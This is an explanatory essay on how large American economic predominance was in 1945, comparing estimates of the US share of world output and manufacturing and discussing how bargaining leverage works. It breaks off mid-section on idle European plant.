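# How large was American economic, financial and military predominance in 1945?

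## What does it mean to say that one country was predominant in 1945?

When the Second World War ended in 1945, the United States had the world's largest economy, most of the gold held in reserve by governments and central banks, and the only atomic bombs. Historians often call this position predominance. The term covers both the claim that the United States had more of certain things than any other country and the claim that foreign governments gave way to Washington as a result. Counting can settle the first claim, but the second also requires other evidence.

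### The world in 1945

The war had wrecked the strongest challengers. The Allies divided Germany into four occupation zones. American bombers had burned out most of Japan's large cities before American troops occupied the country.

Most of the victors were in poor shape too. Britain had sold foreign investments, borrowed heavily from its own empire and come to rely on Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied allies with goods without immediate payment. France had spent four years under German occupation. China had fought Japan for eight years and was about to resume a civil war. The Soviet Union is harder to place because it had lost more than twenty million people and much of its western industry, yet its army stood in Berlin, Warsaw and Budapest, and nobody had an obvious way to remove it. Moscow tried to recover some of its costs by stripping its German zone, but the zone yielded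 little afterwards, according to *Understretch*, a chapter on the limits of economic power.

No army fought on the American mainland, and American industry expanded through the war even though the United States spent heavily on it. The same chapter puts American war spending at 275 billion dollars, against 91 billion for Britain.

Much of the bargaining that followed took place in five sets of talks:

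- **July 1944, Bretton Woods:** delegates from 44 countries meet in New Hampshire and agree on rules for exchange rates, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.
- **September to December 1945, the Anglo-American loan:** British and American officials in Washington negotiate a large dollar credit for Britain.
- **From September 1945, the foreign ministers' meetings:** the wartime allies argue over peace treaties, Germany and Eastern Europe, first in London and then in Moscow.
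- **June 1946, the Baruch Plan:** the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposes international control of atomic energy to the United Nations.
- **June 1947 to April 1948, the Marshall Plan:** the American government offers aid for European recovery, and Congress then authorises it.

### Three ways to state a lead

A country's lead can be measured as a share of the world total, a ratio to the next strongest country, or a length of time. Which of two leads is larger can depend on the measure used.

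In an invented case, one country makes 50 of the world's 100 million tonnes of steel, and its nearest rival makes 40. The same country builds 30,000 of the world's 100,000 aircraft, while fourteen others build 5,000 each. The steel rival increases its output by 5 per cent a year, and the smaller aircraft makers double theirs every year.

| | Steel | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of the world total | 50% | 30% |
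| Ratio to the next country | 1.25 | 6 |
| Time for the next country to reach the leader's present output | about 4.6 years | about 2.6 years |

The lead in steel is larger by share and duration, while the lead in aircraft is larger by ratio. Which lead matters more depends on the situation. A buyer who needs steel quickly will find it hard to avoid a country that makes half of it, even if a rival is close behind. In a war between the leader and any single follower, the sixfold advantage in aircraft looks more important, at least for the first two years.

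Of these measures, only duration is of much use for the atomic bomb. While a single country has all the bombs, its share is 100 per cent whether it owns two or two hundred, and its ratio to the next country is undefined because it would mean dividing by zero. Officials at the time also thought in terms of duration. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of American wartime science, expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Until a lead ends, its length can only be forecast, and the forecast depends on guesses about how fast the follower will progress.

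### Exchange rates, stocks and flows

A country's share of world output is its gross domestic product or national income divided by the world total for the same year. Calculating it requires converting pounds, roubles and yuan into one currency, usually at either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP) rates. Market rates are those at which currencies trade, while a PPP rate is the one at which money would buy the same goods in both countries. *PPP Versus the Market* (Callen 2007) gives the example of a hamburger that costs £2 in London and $4 in New York, which implies a PPP rate of two dollars to the pound. If the pound trades at $1.50, the same British output of £10 billion is worth $20 billion at the PPP rate and $15 billion at the market rate. Actual PPP rates are based on the prices of many goods and services.

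The choice between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity (PPP) can greatly change shares of world output. High-income countries produced 62 per cent of world output in 2021 at market rates but 46 per cent at PPP, according to Conversable Economist's *International Comparisons with a PPP Metric* (2024). The choice can also change which country ranks first. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, a worldwide comparison of prices, puts China at 18.9 per cent of world output at PPP and the United States at 15.5 per cent, but the American economy was larger at that year's market rates.

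Most of the gap comes from goods and services that countries do not trade. A haircut costs less in Lima than in New York, mainly because wages are lower, so converting at market rates counts the same haircut as less output. Callen found that market and PPP rates differed by a factor of two to four for most developing countries but were much closer for rich ones. If something similar held in 1945, switching to PPP would shrink the American lead over China or India far more than the lead over Britain.

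Both methods are less reliable for 1945 than for today. The international programme that collects prices for PPP comparisons began only in 1968, so economists have to work backwards to estimate PPP figures for the 1940s. "Market" exchange rates were only partly set by markets, because governments fixed many of them and restricted who could buy foreign currency.

Callen recommends market exchange rates where money crosses borders and sees a stronger case for PPP in comparing living standards. The same rule makes sense for 1945. A British ministry that wanted American wheat had to find dollars, and low prices for services in London did not help it do so. PPP comes closer to measuring what a country could feed, build and equip from its own resources.

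Annual output is a flow, measured over a period, while gold is a stock, measured on a date. A country's net international investment position is also a stock. It is what the country's residents and government own abroad minus what foreigners own in the country. A country with reserves of 2 billion dollars may look comfortable compared with others, but if it pays out 100 million a month more than it earns abroad, its reserves will be gone in twenty months.

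War also affects stocks and flows differently. Bombed railways can severely cut a year's production, but production may recover quickly once engineers repair them. Repairs do not bring back gold that a government has shipped abroad to pay for weapons. A share of output in 1945 therefore reflects rivals' production near its lowest point, while a share of gold reflects payments and capital movements over many years. The two shares need not match or decline at the same speed.

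### From resources to leverage

The historian Paul Kennedy, whom *Understretch* quotes at length, found a strong correlation between productive resources and victory in the great coalition wars. That correlation does not show whether a government with more steel can get an ally to change its tariffs. The chapter also notes that economic power is "mere potential if it is not harnessed". Leverage is narrower than resources. It is the ability to obtain a concession the other side would not otherwise have made.

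The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) gave an influential account of how trade gives one country power over another. It started from the ordinary gains from trade and used Germany's recent trading methods as a main example. If country B gains a great deal from trading with country A, B would lose that much if A stopped. B's gain therefore measures its dependence on A, and this dependence gives A influence. Hirschman thought that even harmless trade between big and small countries made such influence possible, whether or not anyone had planned it.

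Hirschman's book is mainly about goods, whereas much of what the Americans had to offer in 1945 was money. International financial markets were inactive when he wrote, as a commentary on interest.co.nz points out. His reasoning still extends easily to money. The political scientist David Baldwin (1980) noted in *Interdependence and power* that it applies to any relationship that would be costly to break, which includes a loan.

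Dependence is usually mutual. Baldwin retells a story by the writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and the other bailing. When the rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard for not working hard enough, the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Similarly, a lender whose exporters need the borrower as a customer depends to some extent on the borrower.

In a negotiation, for example, a lender and a borrower might be able to make a loan agreement worth 100 in total, with the terms of the loan deciding how much each gets. Each has an outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The lender can use the money at home, which is worth 40. The borrower can get by on rationed imports, which is worth 20. The agreement adds 40 to the 60 they would have separately. If they split the extra 40 evenly, the lender ends up with 60 and the borrower with 40.

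Suppose the borrower now finds another supplier and would have 50 without a deal. The agreement then adds only 10, and an even split gives the borrower 55 and the lender 45. The lender is as rich as before but gets a worse deal. If the borrower could get 70 elsewhere, the two would make no deal because they would be better off apart.

Suppose that the lender also wants a political concession, such as an end to the borrower's preferential tariffs. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) uses bargaining theory to argue that even a desperate borrower will not necessarily agree, because unequal dependence alone produces no political influence. Both sides must also do better by trading economic benefits for the concession than by bargaining over the economic benefits alone.

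The borrower in the earlier example has an outside option of 20. If giving up its tariffs would leave it 15 worse off and the lender only 10 better off, the lender does better to charge more interest instead. This is still true if the borrower's outside option falls to zero, when the lender's take rises from 60 to 70, all of it in money. But if the outside option is 20 and the concession is worth 25 to the lender, both can gain by trading easier loan terms for the tariff concession. An even split of the gain leaves the lender with 65 and the borrower with 45, each 5 better off than with the loan alone.

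This is a serious objection to inferring influence directly from who needed whom. By 1978, in the essay *Beyond asymmetry*, Hirschman had also come to doubt that trade gave as much influence as his 1945 book had implied. Still, the arithmetic assumes that the lender can always take its advantage in money. A borrower that is desperately short of dollars may be unable to promise more interest, so a political concession may be the only thing it has left to offer. Impatience matters as well as need, because the side that can't wait tends to get worse terms, and that side may not be the poorer one.

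### Why an asset may work in one negotiation and fail in another

Some analysts have tried to reduce national power to a single number. Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, added scores for population and territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplied the sum by a score for strategy and will. The United States scored 35 and the Soviet Union 67.5. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, used this formula as an example of what not to do, because it leaves out who is trying to get whom to do what. He remarked that an architect cannot say whether there is enough timber before deciding whether to build a birdhouse or a cathedral.

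Baldwin tried to explain why strong countries so often fail to get their way. He preferred to compare them to a player with a great bridge hand in a game of poker, rather than to one who had good cards and played them badly. Nuclear weapons, for example, may deter a nuclear attack but hinder a government that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations. Failure is commonly blamed on leaders' lack of skill or will, but an analyst can use that explanation to defend any estimate of a country's power, however bad.

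How far this holds is debatable. Baldwin offered it as a working assumption, to be revised where evidence shows that an asset is useful in many kinds of dispute, and he expected money to be among the more versatile assets. If he was right about money, American dollars should have won a wider range of concessions after 1945 than the atomic bomb did, which can be checked against the negotiations of those years.

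### A test for leverage

For each negotiation, three questions separate leverage from mere wealth or strength:

1. What did the other side want?
2. What was its outside option?
3. Did its position change when the American government offered, withheld or displayed the asset in question?

Offering a reward is as much an exercise of power as making a threat. Baldwin treated rewards as a normal means of influence and said he had never come across foreign aid with no strings attached.

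The last question is the hardest, because it requires a judgement about what would have happened anyway. Baldwin gives the example of the threat "Breathe or I'll shoot", which nearly always appears to succeed. Similarly, if Soviet leaders had no plan to attack Western Europe in 1946, the absence of an attack is no evidence that the bomb stopped them. Influence can also be underestimated, because a government that expects pressure may give ground before anyone applies it, and the minutes will then show no change of position. An ally might also want American money, troops and goodwill at the same time, so its concession cannot be attributed to any one of them.

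Private records help with some of this because they can show what a government wanted before the talks and what it feared if they failed. Some exist even for the Soviet side. The documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the atomic talks of 1946 closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

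## Did the United States produce half of the world's output?

The United States probably did not produce half of the world's output in 1945. It did account for more than half of the world's manufacturing at the end of the war, and people often quote the same fraction for the whole economy. Estimates of its share of total output are lower, but how much lower depends on the prices used to add up that output, including the prices assigned to military goods such as bombers.

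### Where the half comes from

Many readers will know the figure from Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which quotes the economic historian William Ashworth. Ashworth credited the United States with more than half of the world's manufacturing production but only a third of world production of "goods of all types".

Ashworth's two figures, half of the world's manufactures and a third of its goods, are consistent because goods also include crops, timber, coal and oil. For example, if factories accounted for half the value of the world's goods, the United States would have produced about a sixth of what came from farms, forests and mines. Neither figure covers services such as transport, shops, housing and government, which make up a large part of gross domestic product (GDP), so even the third is not a share of world output in the usual sense.

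Kennedy distinguishes the two fractions when he quotes Ashworth, but a later passage is easier to misread. There he writes that the United States could not have kept "its one-half share of 1945" while new factories were opening all over the globe. He means its share of manufacturing, and he goes on to give figures showing that share falling. But the paragraph begins with the American share of "wealth, production, and trade", and it soon turns to gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP. Kennedy cites CIA figures for the American share of world GNP of 26 per cent in 1960 and 21.5 per cent in 1980. A hurried reader could conclude, though Kennedy does not claim it, that the United States had half of world GNP in 1945 and lost nearly half of that share in fifteen years.

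The other well-known claim of one half comes from George Kennan, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. In the staff's memorandum PPS/23 of February 1948, he wrote that Americans had "about 50% of the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its population", a disparity he expected to attract envy and resentment. The remark comes in a section on the Far East, where Kennan thought his government was badly overextended. He gave no source for the number and did not define wealth.

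Wealth in the strict sense includes land, buildings and machines, and it is hard to see how anyone could have added it up for the whole world in 1948. If Kennan meant income, his figure can be tested. If Americans had half of the world's income and were 6.3 per cent of its people, the average American would have had about fifteen times the income of the average person elsewhere. Most such comparisons use historical estimates compiled by the economist Angus Maddison. His figures for 1950, in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), imply a ratio of about six. Kennan's population figure is much closer to Maddison's, which is 6.0 per cent. The memorandum is poor evidence about output, though it is useful for showing how a senior official saw his country's position.

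### What the estimates measure

Maddison estimates that the United States produced 27.3 per cent of world GDP in 1950, measured at purchasing power parity. He compares countries' price levels in 1990, then works backwards using each country's own growth record. The results are in "1990 international dollars", a unit meant to buy the same amount everywhere. His table of world totals has no figure for 1945. The last year it covers before 1950 is 1913, when the American share was 18.9 per cent.

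Lovemoney's popular article *The world's biggest economies the decade you were born* uses Maddison's data to give a share of 20.7 per cent for 1940. Other economists have kept revising the data. The releases listed in UCLA's notes include a 2018 rebasing with new income comparisons and a further update in 2023, so the 27.3 per cent figure comes from an older version.

Estimates at market exchange rates are much higher. The military historian Christopher Lawrence, in *U.S. versus The World (GDP)*, divides American GDP by the World Bank's world total in current dollars and gets 40 per cent for 1960.

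| Source | Year | Coverage | Price basis | American share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashworth, quoted by Kennedy | End of the war | Manufacturing | Not stated | More than 50% |
| Ashworth, quoted by Kennedy | End of the war | Goods of all types | Not stated | 33% |
| Kennan, for the Policy Planning Staff | 1948 | "Wealth" | Not stated | About 50% |
| lovemoney, from Maddison's data | 1940 | GDP | PPP | 20.7% |
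| Maddison | 1950 | GDP | PPP | 27.3% |
| CIA, quoted by Kennedy | 1960 | GNP | Not stated | 26% |
| Lawrence, from World Bank data | 1960 | GDP | Market exchange rates | 40% |

The last two rows are for the same year but differ by 14 percentage points. The obvious explanation is that the currencies were converted differently. Kennedy does not say how the CIA converted them, but the CIA's figure is close to Maddison's for 1950.

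Shares at market exchange rates can also change for reasons that have little to do with production. On Lawrence's figures, the American share dropped from 39 per cent in 1970 to 26 per cent in 1980, while the CIA series fell by less than 5 percentage points over twenty years. Lawrence attributes the drop to growth in Western Europe and Japan, which must be part of it. But the dollar also lost value against the mark and the yen after the Nixon administration let it float in the early 1970s. A weaker dollar lowers the American share even if American output stays the same.

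### The price of a bomber

None of these estimates is for 1945, and working back from 1950 is difficult. GDP uses prices to add up unlike things, so to compare two years, a statistician has to value the output of both in the same prices. The choice of prices usually makes a modest difference to the result, but it makes a large one when a country switches from building bombers back to building cars, as the United States did after the war.

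A hypothetical economy makes 10 bombers and 100 cars in the last year of a war, and 1 bomber and 130 cars a few years later. If a bomber costs as much as 5 cars, output has fallen from 150 cars' worth to 135, or by 10 per cent. If a statistician values the same production at prices from a later decade, when a bomber costs as much as 8 cars, output has fallen from 180 cars' worth to 138, or by 23 per cent.

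Something very similar happened in the American accounts. Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles them, featured estimates that valued every year's output at a single year's prices. It then switched to "chained" estimates. For each pair of neighbouring years, the BEA calculates growth using each year's prices in turn and takes the geometric mean of the two results. It then multiplies the yearly changes together. Two BEA officials, Landefeld and Parker, explained the change in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, published in the May 1997 issue of the agency's journal, the Survey of Current Business.

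The years after the war were one of Landefeld and Parker's main examples. American GDP fell by 25 per cent from 1944 to 1947 at 1987 prices, but by 13 per cent on the chained measure. They blamed much of the larger fall on 1987 prices for defence equipment, which were high compared with the prices of the late 1940s.

The same article has a table of chained estimates in 1952 dollars, which suit this period better than more recent dollars do:

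| Billions of chained 1952 dollars | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 327.9 | 324.3 | 288.6 | 285.2 | 321.2 |
| National defence | 144.0 | 123.9 | 30.0 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Consumer spending | 154.4 | 164.1 | 184.3 | 188.0 | 209.9 |

Defence spending was nearly two-fifths of GDP in 1945 and fell by three-quarters the following year. Consumer spending rose by 12 per cent over the same period, so most households would hardly have noticed the "collapse" of 1946. Recorded exports more than doubled, so the smaller economy of 1946 was arguably more useful to foreign governments that wanted grain or machinery.

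Some of the lost output was military pay, which the accounts count as production. Higgs, in *Wartime Prosperity*, notes that the armed forces grew to more than 12 million people by 1945. Official unemployment fell from 14.6 per cent in 1940 to 1.2 per cent in 1944, but Higgs argues that conscription on that scale made a huge fall inevitable and that people usually misread the figure. GDP calls for similar caution, because the accounts recorded a loss of output when a soldier went home and took a month to find work.

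Maddison's American series still follows the older method. According to the blog post *1946 & all that* (2010), it shows GDP falling from 1.64 trillion international dollars in 1945 to a little over 1.3 trillion in 1946. That is a drop of more than a fifth, compared with 11 per cent in the BEA's chained series.

The post uses prices to test which is more believable. At the prices of the day, American GDP barely changed, from 223 billion dollars in 1945 to 222.1 billion in 1946. If the quantity of output had fallen by a fifth, prices would have had to rise by about a quarter to keep its money value the same. Consumer prices rose by a little over 8 per cent on average that year, and the BEA's broader price index rose by 12 per cent, which matches the smaller fall in output almost exactly.

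Maddison knew about the problem. He preferred the older series largely because he doubted that American output could have nearly doubled between 1937 and 1950, as the chained series implies. The post argues that 1937 was still a poor year by the standards of the 1920s, and that both series show output doubling between 1937 and 1944.

The chained series seems to be the better guide. The main complication is that wartime price controls held official prices down, and some of the inflation in 1946 came from the end of those controls. If goods were in effect more expensive in 1945 than official prices showed, real output that year was lower and the fall in 1946 was even smaller. That would be further evidence against Maddison's high figure for 1945.

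### Working out the share for 1945

Maddison's series puts American GDP at 1.456 trillion in 1950 and 1.64 trillion in 1945. In the BEA's chained series, output in 1945 is about 1 per cent above that of 1950, which gives 1.47 trillion for 1945 when applied to Maddison's 1950 figure. The difference between the two estimates for 1945 is about 10 per cent of the American economy and comes entirely from the choice of prices.

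According to *1946 & all that*, the fall in American output in 1946, on Maddison's figures, was equal to 7 per cent of world output in 1945. The fall was about 0.34 trillion, so world output in 1945 must have been about 4.86 trillion, of which 3.22 trillion came from outside the United States. The rest of the world produced about 3.57 trillion in 1940, on lovemoney's figures, and 3.87 trillion in 1950, on Maddison's. A 1945 level about a tenth below that of 1940 seems plausible, since much of Europe and East Asia lay in ruins.

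The 7 per cent figure is rounded, however, so a second total is a useful check. It deliberately assumes that the rest of the world produced as much in 1945 as it did in 1950. That is surely too high, so the resulting American share is close to a minimum.

| American output in 1945 | Rest of the world at 3.22 trillion | Rest of the world at 3.87 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 trillion (Maddison's series) | 34% | 30% |
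| 1.47 trillion (chained series) | 31% | 28% |

Taking a tenth off American output lowers the American share by only 2 or 3 points, because it also lowers the world total. Rounding matters about as much. If the 7 per cent was rounded from a figure between 6.5 and 7.5, the 34 per cent in the table could be anything from 31 to 36.

None of these figures is near a half. To produce half of the world's output, the United States would have had to match the rest of the world's 3.22 trillion, about twice Maddison's estimate of American output. Disputes about deflators are too small to explain the difference.

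Kennedy's figures for American GNP also point to the lower end. In 1939 dollars, they rise from 89 billion in 1939 to 135 billion in 1945, an increase of 52 per cent, whereas Maddison's data show a rise of 76 per cent between 1940 and 1945. Applying Kennedy's 52 per cent to Maddison's figure for 1940, which was already a better year than 1939, gives about 1.41 trillion for 1945 and a share of about 30 per cent. Kennedy's series is older and deserves less weight than the BEA's, but the discrepancy shows that even the size of the wartime boom is uncertain.

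There is also reason to think that all these PPP shares are too low. If the chained series is right, Maddison's American figures for the years before 1946 are too high compared with his later ones and should all be lowered. But *1946 & all that* points out that this would leave the United States with only a sixth of world output in 1913, whereas data at the prices of the time suggest closer to a quarter. The cause may be the use of 1990 price levels to compare countries so long ago. Correcting for this could add a few points to the 1945 share, though nobody can say how many without rebuilding the estimates for other countries too.

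### At market exchange rates

A share calculated at market exchange rates avoids the deflator problem because it uses that year's prices. American output was 223 billion dollars, but other countries' output is harder to measure because exchange controls and rationing made official rates and prices a poor guide to value.

Lawrence's 40 per cent for 1960 still allows a rough estimate for 1945. The American share at PPP seems to have changed little during the 1950s, if the CIA's 26 per cent for 1960 is comparable with Maddison's 27.3 per cent for 1950, so 40 per cent is a reasonable guess for 1950 at market rates as well. That means 40 units of output in the United States for every 60 elsewhere. On the same scale, output elsewhere in 1945 was about 50, in line with the totals above, and American output was about 40 on the chained series or 45 on Maddison's. This gives an American share of 45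 to 47 per cent.

At market exchange rates the American share is much closer to a half, and this measure is probably the best basis for the popular claim. But the estimate could be too high or too low. Britain held the pound at 4.03 dollars until September 1949, then devalued it to 2.80. At the earlier rate British output was worth 44 per cent more in dollars, which makes the American share smaller. On the other hand, Europe and Japan count for more at market rates than at PPP, and their production had fallen furthest, which makes the American share larger. A figure in the low forties is as easy to defend as one in the high forties.

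By Callen's rule, the higher share applies to questions about loans and imports, and the lower share to questions about what each country could do on its own.

### The Soviet Union and Britain

Ratios to the strongest rivals avoid the need for a world total. Maddison's figures for 1950, in billions of international dollars, are as follows.

| Country | GDP in 1950 | Share of world | American GDP as a multiple |
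|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,456 | 27.3% | – |
| Soviet Union | 510 | 9.6% | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 348 | 6.5% | 4.2 |
| Germany | 265 | 5.0% | 5.5 |
| China | 240 | 4.5% | 6.1 |
| Japan | 161 | 3.0% | 9.0 |

American output was slightly larger than that of all Western Europe combined, which was 1,396 billion. No other country came close, but the Soviet Union produced more than a third as much as the United States, making it a more substantial economic rival than the phrase "half of the world's output" suggests.

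The ratios were wider in 1945. Britain had escaped invasion, so its output in 1950 is probably a fair stand-in for its output in 1945. On that assumption, the American economy was 4.2 times the size of the British one on the chained series and 4.7 times on Maddison's. Soviet output in 1945 is harder to estimate because of the wartime destruction. If it was two-thirds of its 1950 level, the American economy was between 4.3 and 4.8 times the size of the Soviet one. If it was four-fifths, the multiple was between 3.6 and 4.0. Roughly four to one is a sensible estimate for both countries.

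The Soviet ratio has no useful equivalent at market exchange rates, because the rouble was not traded on a market. The ratio to Britain is better supported. Maddison reports that the economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared British and American output sector by sector, using weights from 1937, and got results compatible with Maddison's. Leandro Prados, who estimated past price levels statistically, got rather different results. He puts British income per head in 1900 at 8 per cent below the American level, while Maddison puts it 10 per cent above. Maddison thought Prados's method too unreliable to overturn his own figures. A disagreement of that size would turn a ratio of 4.2 into about 5, which would not change the general picture.

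The ratio of American to British output depends more on whether the empire is counted as part of Britain. The British and French alliance of 1938, including its colonial empires, had nearly 700 million people, a third of the world's population, according to Harrison's *The economics of World War II*. India alone, by then independent, had an output of 222 billion in 1950. Adding that to Britain's output would cut the ratio from 4.2 to 2.6. But Britain could not use Indian output as it used its own. It had gone into debt to pay for much of what it took from India during the war, so the ratio to Britain alone better measures the resources behind British negotiators.

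### How much of the peak was temporary

Kennedy called American power in 1945 "artificially high" and compared it with Britain's in 1815. The estimates partly support him. On Maddison's figures, the American share of world output rose from 21 per cent in 1940 to 34 per cent in 1945, then fell to 27 per cent by 1950, losing about half of the wartime gain. With chained prices throughout, the shares are about 19, 31 and 27 per cent, and the loss is only a third of the gain.

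The two series also imply different causes for the decline in the American share between 1945 and 1950. In the chained series, American output was almost the same in both years, so the whole decline came from recovery abroad. In Maddison's series, American output fell by 11 per cent, which explains about two-fifths of the decline.

Much of the drop came almost at once. The War Department cancelled contracts worth nearly 23 billion dollars in August 1945, and war plants shed 2.5 million workers in the first month of peace. A figure for the calendar year 1945 therefore mostly reflects a war economy that was already closing down when British officials arrived in Washington to ask for a loan. For 1946, the American share is about 29 per cent at PPP on either price basis, because Maddison's series and the BEA's agree closely from that year on. The deflator problem affects the size of the peak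 but hardly changes the American share during most of the negotiations that followed.

The American share of world output declined slowly after 1946. It was still 27 per cent in 1950, well above its prewar level, and Maddison puts it at 22 per cent in 1973. American output more than doubled over those years, but output in the rest of the world more than tripled.

A defensible estimate of the US share of world output in 1945 is 30 to 35 per cent at PPP and 40 to 47 per cent at market exchange rates, though the market-rate range is less certain. From 1946 to 1950 the share was 27 to 29 per cent at PPP and about 40 per cent at market rates.

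## How much of the world's manufacturing was American?

American factories probably made about half of the world's manufactures in 1947, and perhaps somewhat more in 1945. That is well above the American share of total world output.

### Building a world total

To calculate a country's share of world manufacturing, statisticians start with each country's value added in a base year. Value added is what factories receive for their goods minus what they pay for materials, so it does not count the steel in a tractor twice. Statisticians then use each country's production index to estimate its value added in later years, and divide one country's figure by the total for all countries.

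The method needs an index for every large producer, and nobody has a full set for 1945. Germany was under four occupation authorities, and the Soviet government published little that foreigners could use. Economic historians often skip these years. Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson (2012) collected figures for as many countries as they could in *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007*, but their data periods jump from 1920-1938 to 1950-1972.

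The American share of world manufacturing can be roughly calculated for late 1947. The United Nations' *Salient Features of the World Economic Situation 1945-47* (1948) has production indices for most of the large economies. H. C. Hillmann's estimates for about 1937, in a *Statistical Appendix* on machinery production and the great powers, provide the base-year shares.

| | Share of world manufacturing, about 1937 | Output in 1947 (prewar = 100) | Weighted output |
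|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.1 | 163 | 57.2 |
| Soviet Union | 14.1 | 100 | 14.1 |
| Germany | 11.4 | 44 | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 115 | 10.8 |
| France | 4.5 | 89 | 4.0 |
| Japan | 3.5 | 35 (assumed) | 1.2 |
| Italy | 2.7 | 72 | 1.9 |
| All others | 19.3 | 115 (assumed) | 22.2 |
| World | 100 | | 116.4 |

The American share comes to 49 per cent, or 56 per cent without the Soviet Union. Changing the guess for "all others" to 100 or 130 moves the first figure by little more than a percentage point. The other inputs are also imperfect. The German index is the midpoint of those for the American and British zones, and the Soviet index compares late 1947 with 1940, when output was probably higher than in 1937. Correcting for the Soviet base year would lower the American share a little.

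The official estimate closest to 1945 is for 1950. The United Nations' *World Economic Survey 1961* (1962) puts the American share of the world's manufacturing value added at 51.2 per cent, in 1953 dollars, but excludes the centrally planned economies, chiefly the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. According to another United Nations study, cited in the *Statistical Appendix*, the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had 14.7 per cent of the world's engineering output in 1950. If they had a similar share of all manufacturing, the American share of the world total would be about 44 per cent.

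That agrees well with the figure of about 45 per cent for 1953 that writers usually quote from the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Work on industrialisation often starts from his long-run estimates, published in 1982. For instance, Grübler's *Industrialization as a Historical Phenomenon* (1995) uses an updated version to measure the growth of world industry since 1750.

| Year | American share without the Soviet Union or its bloc | American share of the whole world |
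|---|---|---|
| About 1937 | 41% | 35% |
| 1938 | 36% | – |
| Late 1947 | 56% | 49% |
| 1950 | 51% | about 44% |
| 1953 | – | about 45% |
| 1960 | 44% | – |

Leaving out the Soviet bloc adds 6 or 7 percentage points to the American share, which can raise it from below half to above half. It is easy to mistakenly compare a figure that includes the bloc with one that excludes it. The choice of prewar year matters almost as much. American industry was in a deep recession in 1938, so the wartime gain is larger when measured from 1938 than from 1937.

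The American share was probably higher in 1945 than in 1947. In the summer of 1945, industrial output was below a quarter of its prewar level in Germany, Austria and Italy, and about a third in Belgium and the Netherlands, while American plants kept making weapons until August. Ashworth's figure of "more than half" is therefore plausible for manufacturing, although for 1945 it depends partly on the prices assigned to weapons, as GDP estimates do.

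### Steel, coal and ships

Measuring output in physical quantities avoids the problem of prices. The United Nations published indices for several basic goods, from which the American share can be calculated. Between 1937 and 1947, steel output rose by 47 per cent in the United States and fell by 35 per cent elsewhere, while the total rose by 1 per cent. For these figures to be consistent, the United States must have produced about 44 per cent of the total in 1937 and 64 per cent in 1947.

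| | American share before the war | American share in 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 44% | 64% |
| Pig iron | 42% | 63% |
| Coal | 40% | 53% |
| Zinc | 33% | 50% |
| Electricity | 37% | 47% |
| Cement | 27% | 42% |
| Merchant shipping | 17% | 53% |

All the rows except shipping exclude the Soviet Union, and rounding could change most of the figures by about a percentage point. Soviet steelworks made 17.7 million tonnes in 1937. If they made about as much in 1947, the American share of world steel production was closer to 56 per cent.

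Shipping changed the most. The American merchant fleet grew from 11.5 million gross tons in 1939 to 40.5 million in 1947, while the British Empire's shrank from 21 million to 17.5 million. Japan, Germany and Italy each lost around four-fifths of their tonnage. However, 11 million tons of the American fleet were laid up in reserve, and excluding those ships lowers the American share from 53 to 45 per cent.

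A country's fleet includes ships built years earlier, so its size is also a poor guide to how much the country was still building. In mid-1947 British yards had more than half of the tonnage under construction outside the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan, while American yards had less than 5 per cent.

Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal, raise the same difficulty. American firms made 307,000 of them in 1942, against 166,000 in Germany and 96,000 in Britain. Yet in the late 1940s the United States made only about 30 per cent of the combined American and European total, according to the *Statistical Appendix*. Its share was low because the government had released surplus military tools to industry, so manufacturers already had many machines and less reason to order new ones.

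The United States already led the world in the production of machinery as a whole in the 1920s. In a survey for a 1927 League of Nations conference, Karl Lange, a representative of the German machine builders, estimated that it had produced 57.6 per cent of the world's machinery in 1925. The *Statistical Appendix* gives 55.2 per cent for 1948 in a roughly similar category. The two estimates use different methods, but they suggest that the war restored an American position that the Depression had interrupted.

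### Expansion at home and idle plant abroad

The American share rose because American output grew and output in many other countries fell. The relative importance of these two changes depends on the product. For steel, they mattered about equally. The American share of steel output was 44 per cent in 1937. The growth in American output alone would have raised it to 53 or 54 per cent, and the fall in foreign output alone would have raised it to almost 55 per cent.

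For manufacturing as a whole, American growth mattered much more than foreign decline by late 1947. In the rough calculation above, foreign output was only about 9 per cent below its prewar level. American growth alone would have raised the American share from 35 to 47 per cent, while the foreign decline alone would have raised it to 37 per cent. This understates the war's effect abroad, because foreign industry would presumably have grown in ten years of peace. Even so, the common view that America predominated because other countries lay in ruins fits 1945 better than 1947.

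The American growth came partly from new wartime plant and partly from putting existing plant and workers back to work after the Depression. The *Statistical Appendix* estimates the American share of machinery production in 1938 at 27.5 per cent, but suggests that the American share of capacity was closer to 40 per cent.

Much of the fall in European production also came from plants that were intact but idle. The United Nations found that war damage to steelworks was limited outside Poland and Germany, and that about 20 per cent of German steel installations were damaged. In 1946 the western zones of Germany produced 15 per cent as much steel as the whole country had in 1937. Comparing the western zones with the whole country exaggerates the fall, but the damage was too small to explain most of it.

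Germany's stock of metalworking machine tools rose by 62 per cent, from 1.42 million in 1939 to 2.3 million in 1945. The *Statistical Appendix* describes the German machinery industry as "in ruins" at the end of the war, which is a fair description of its output but misleading about its equipment.

Several shortages kept this plant idle:

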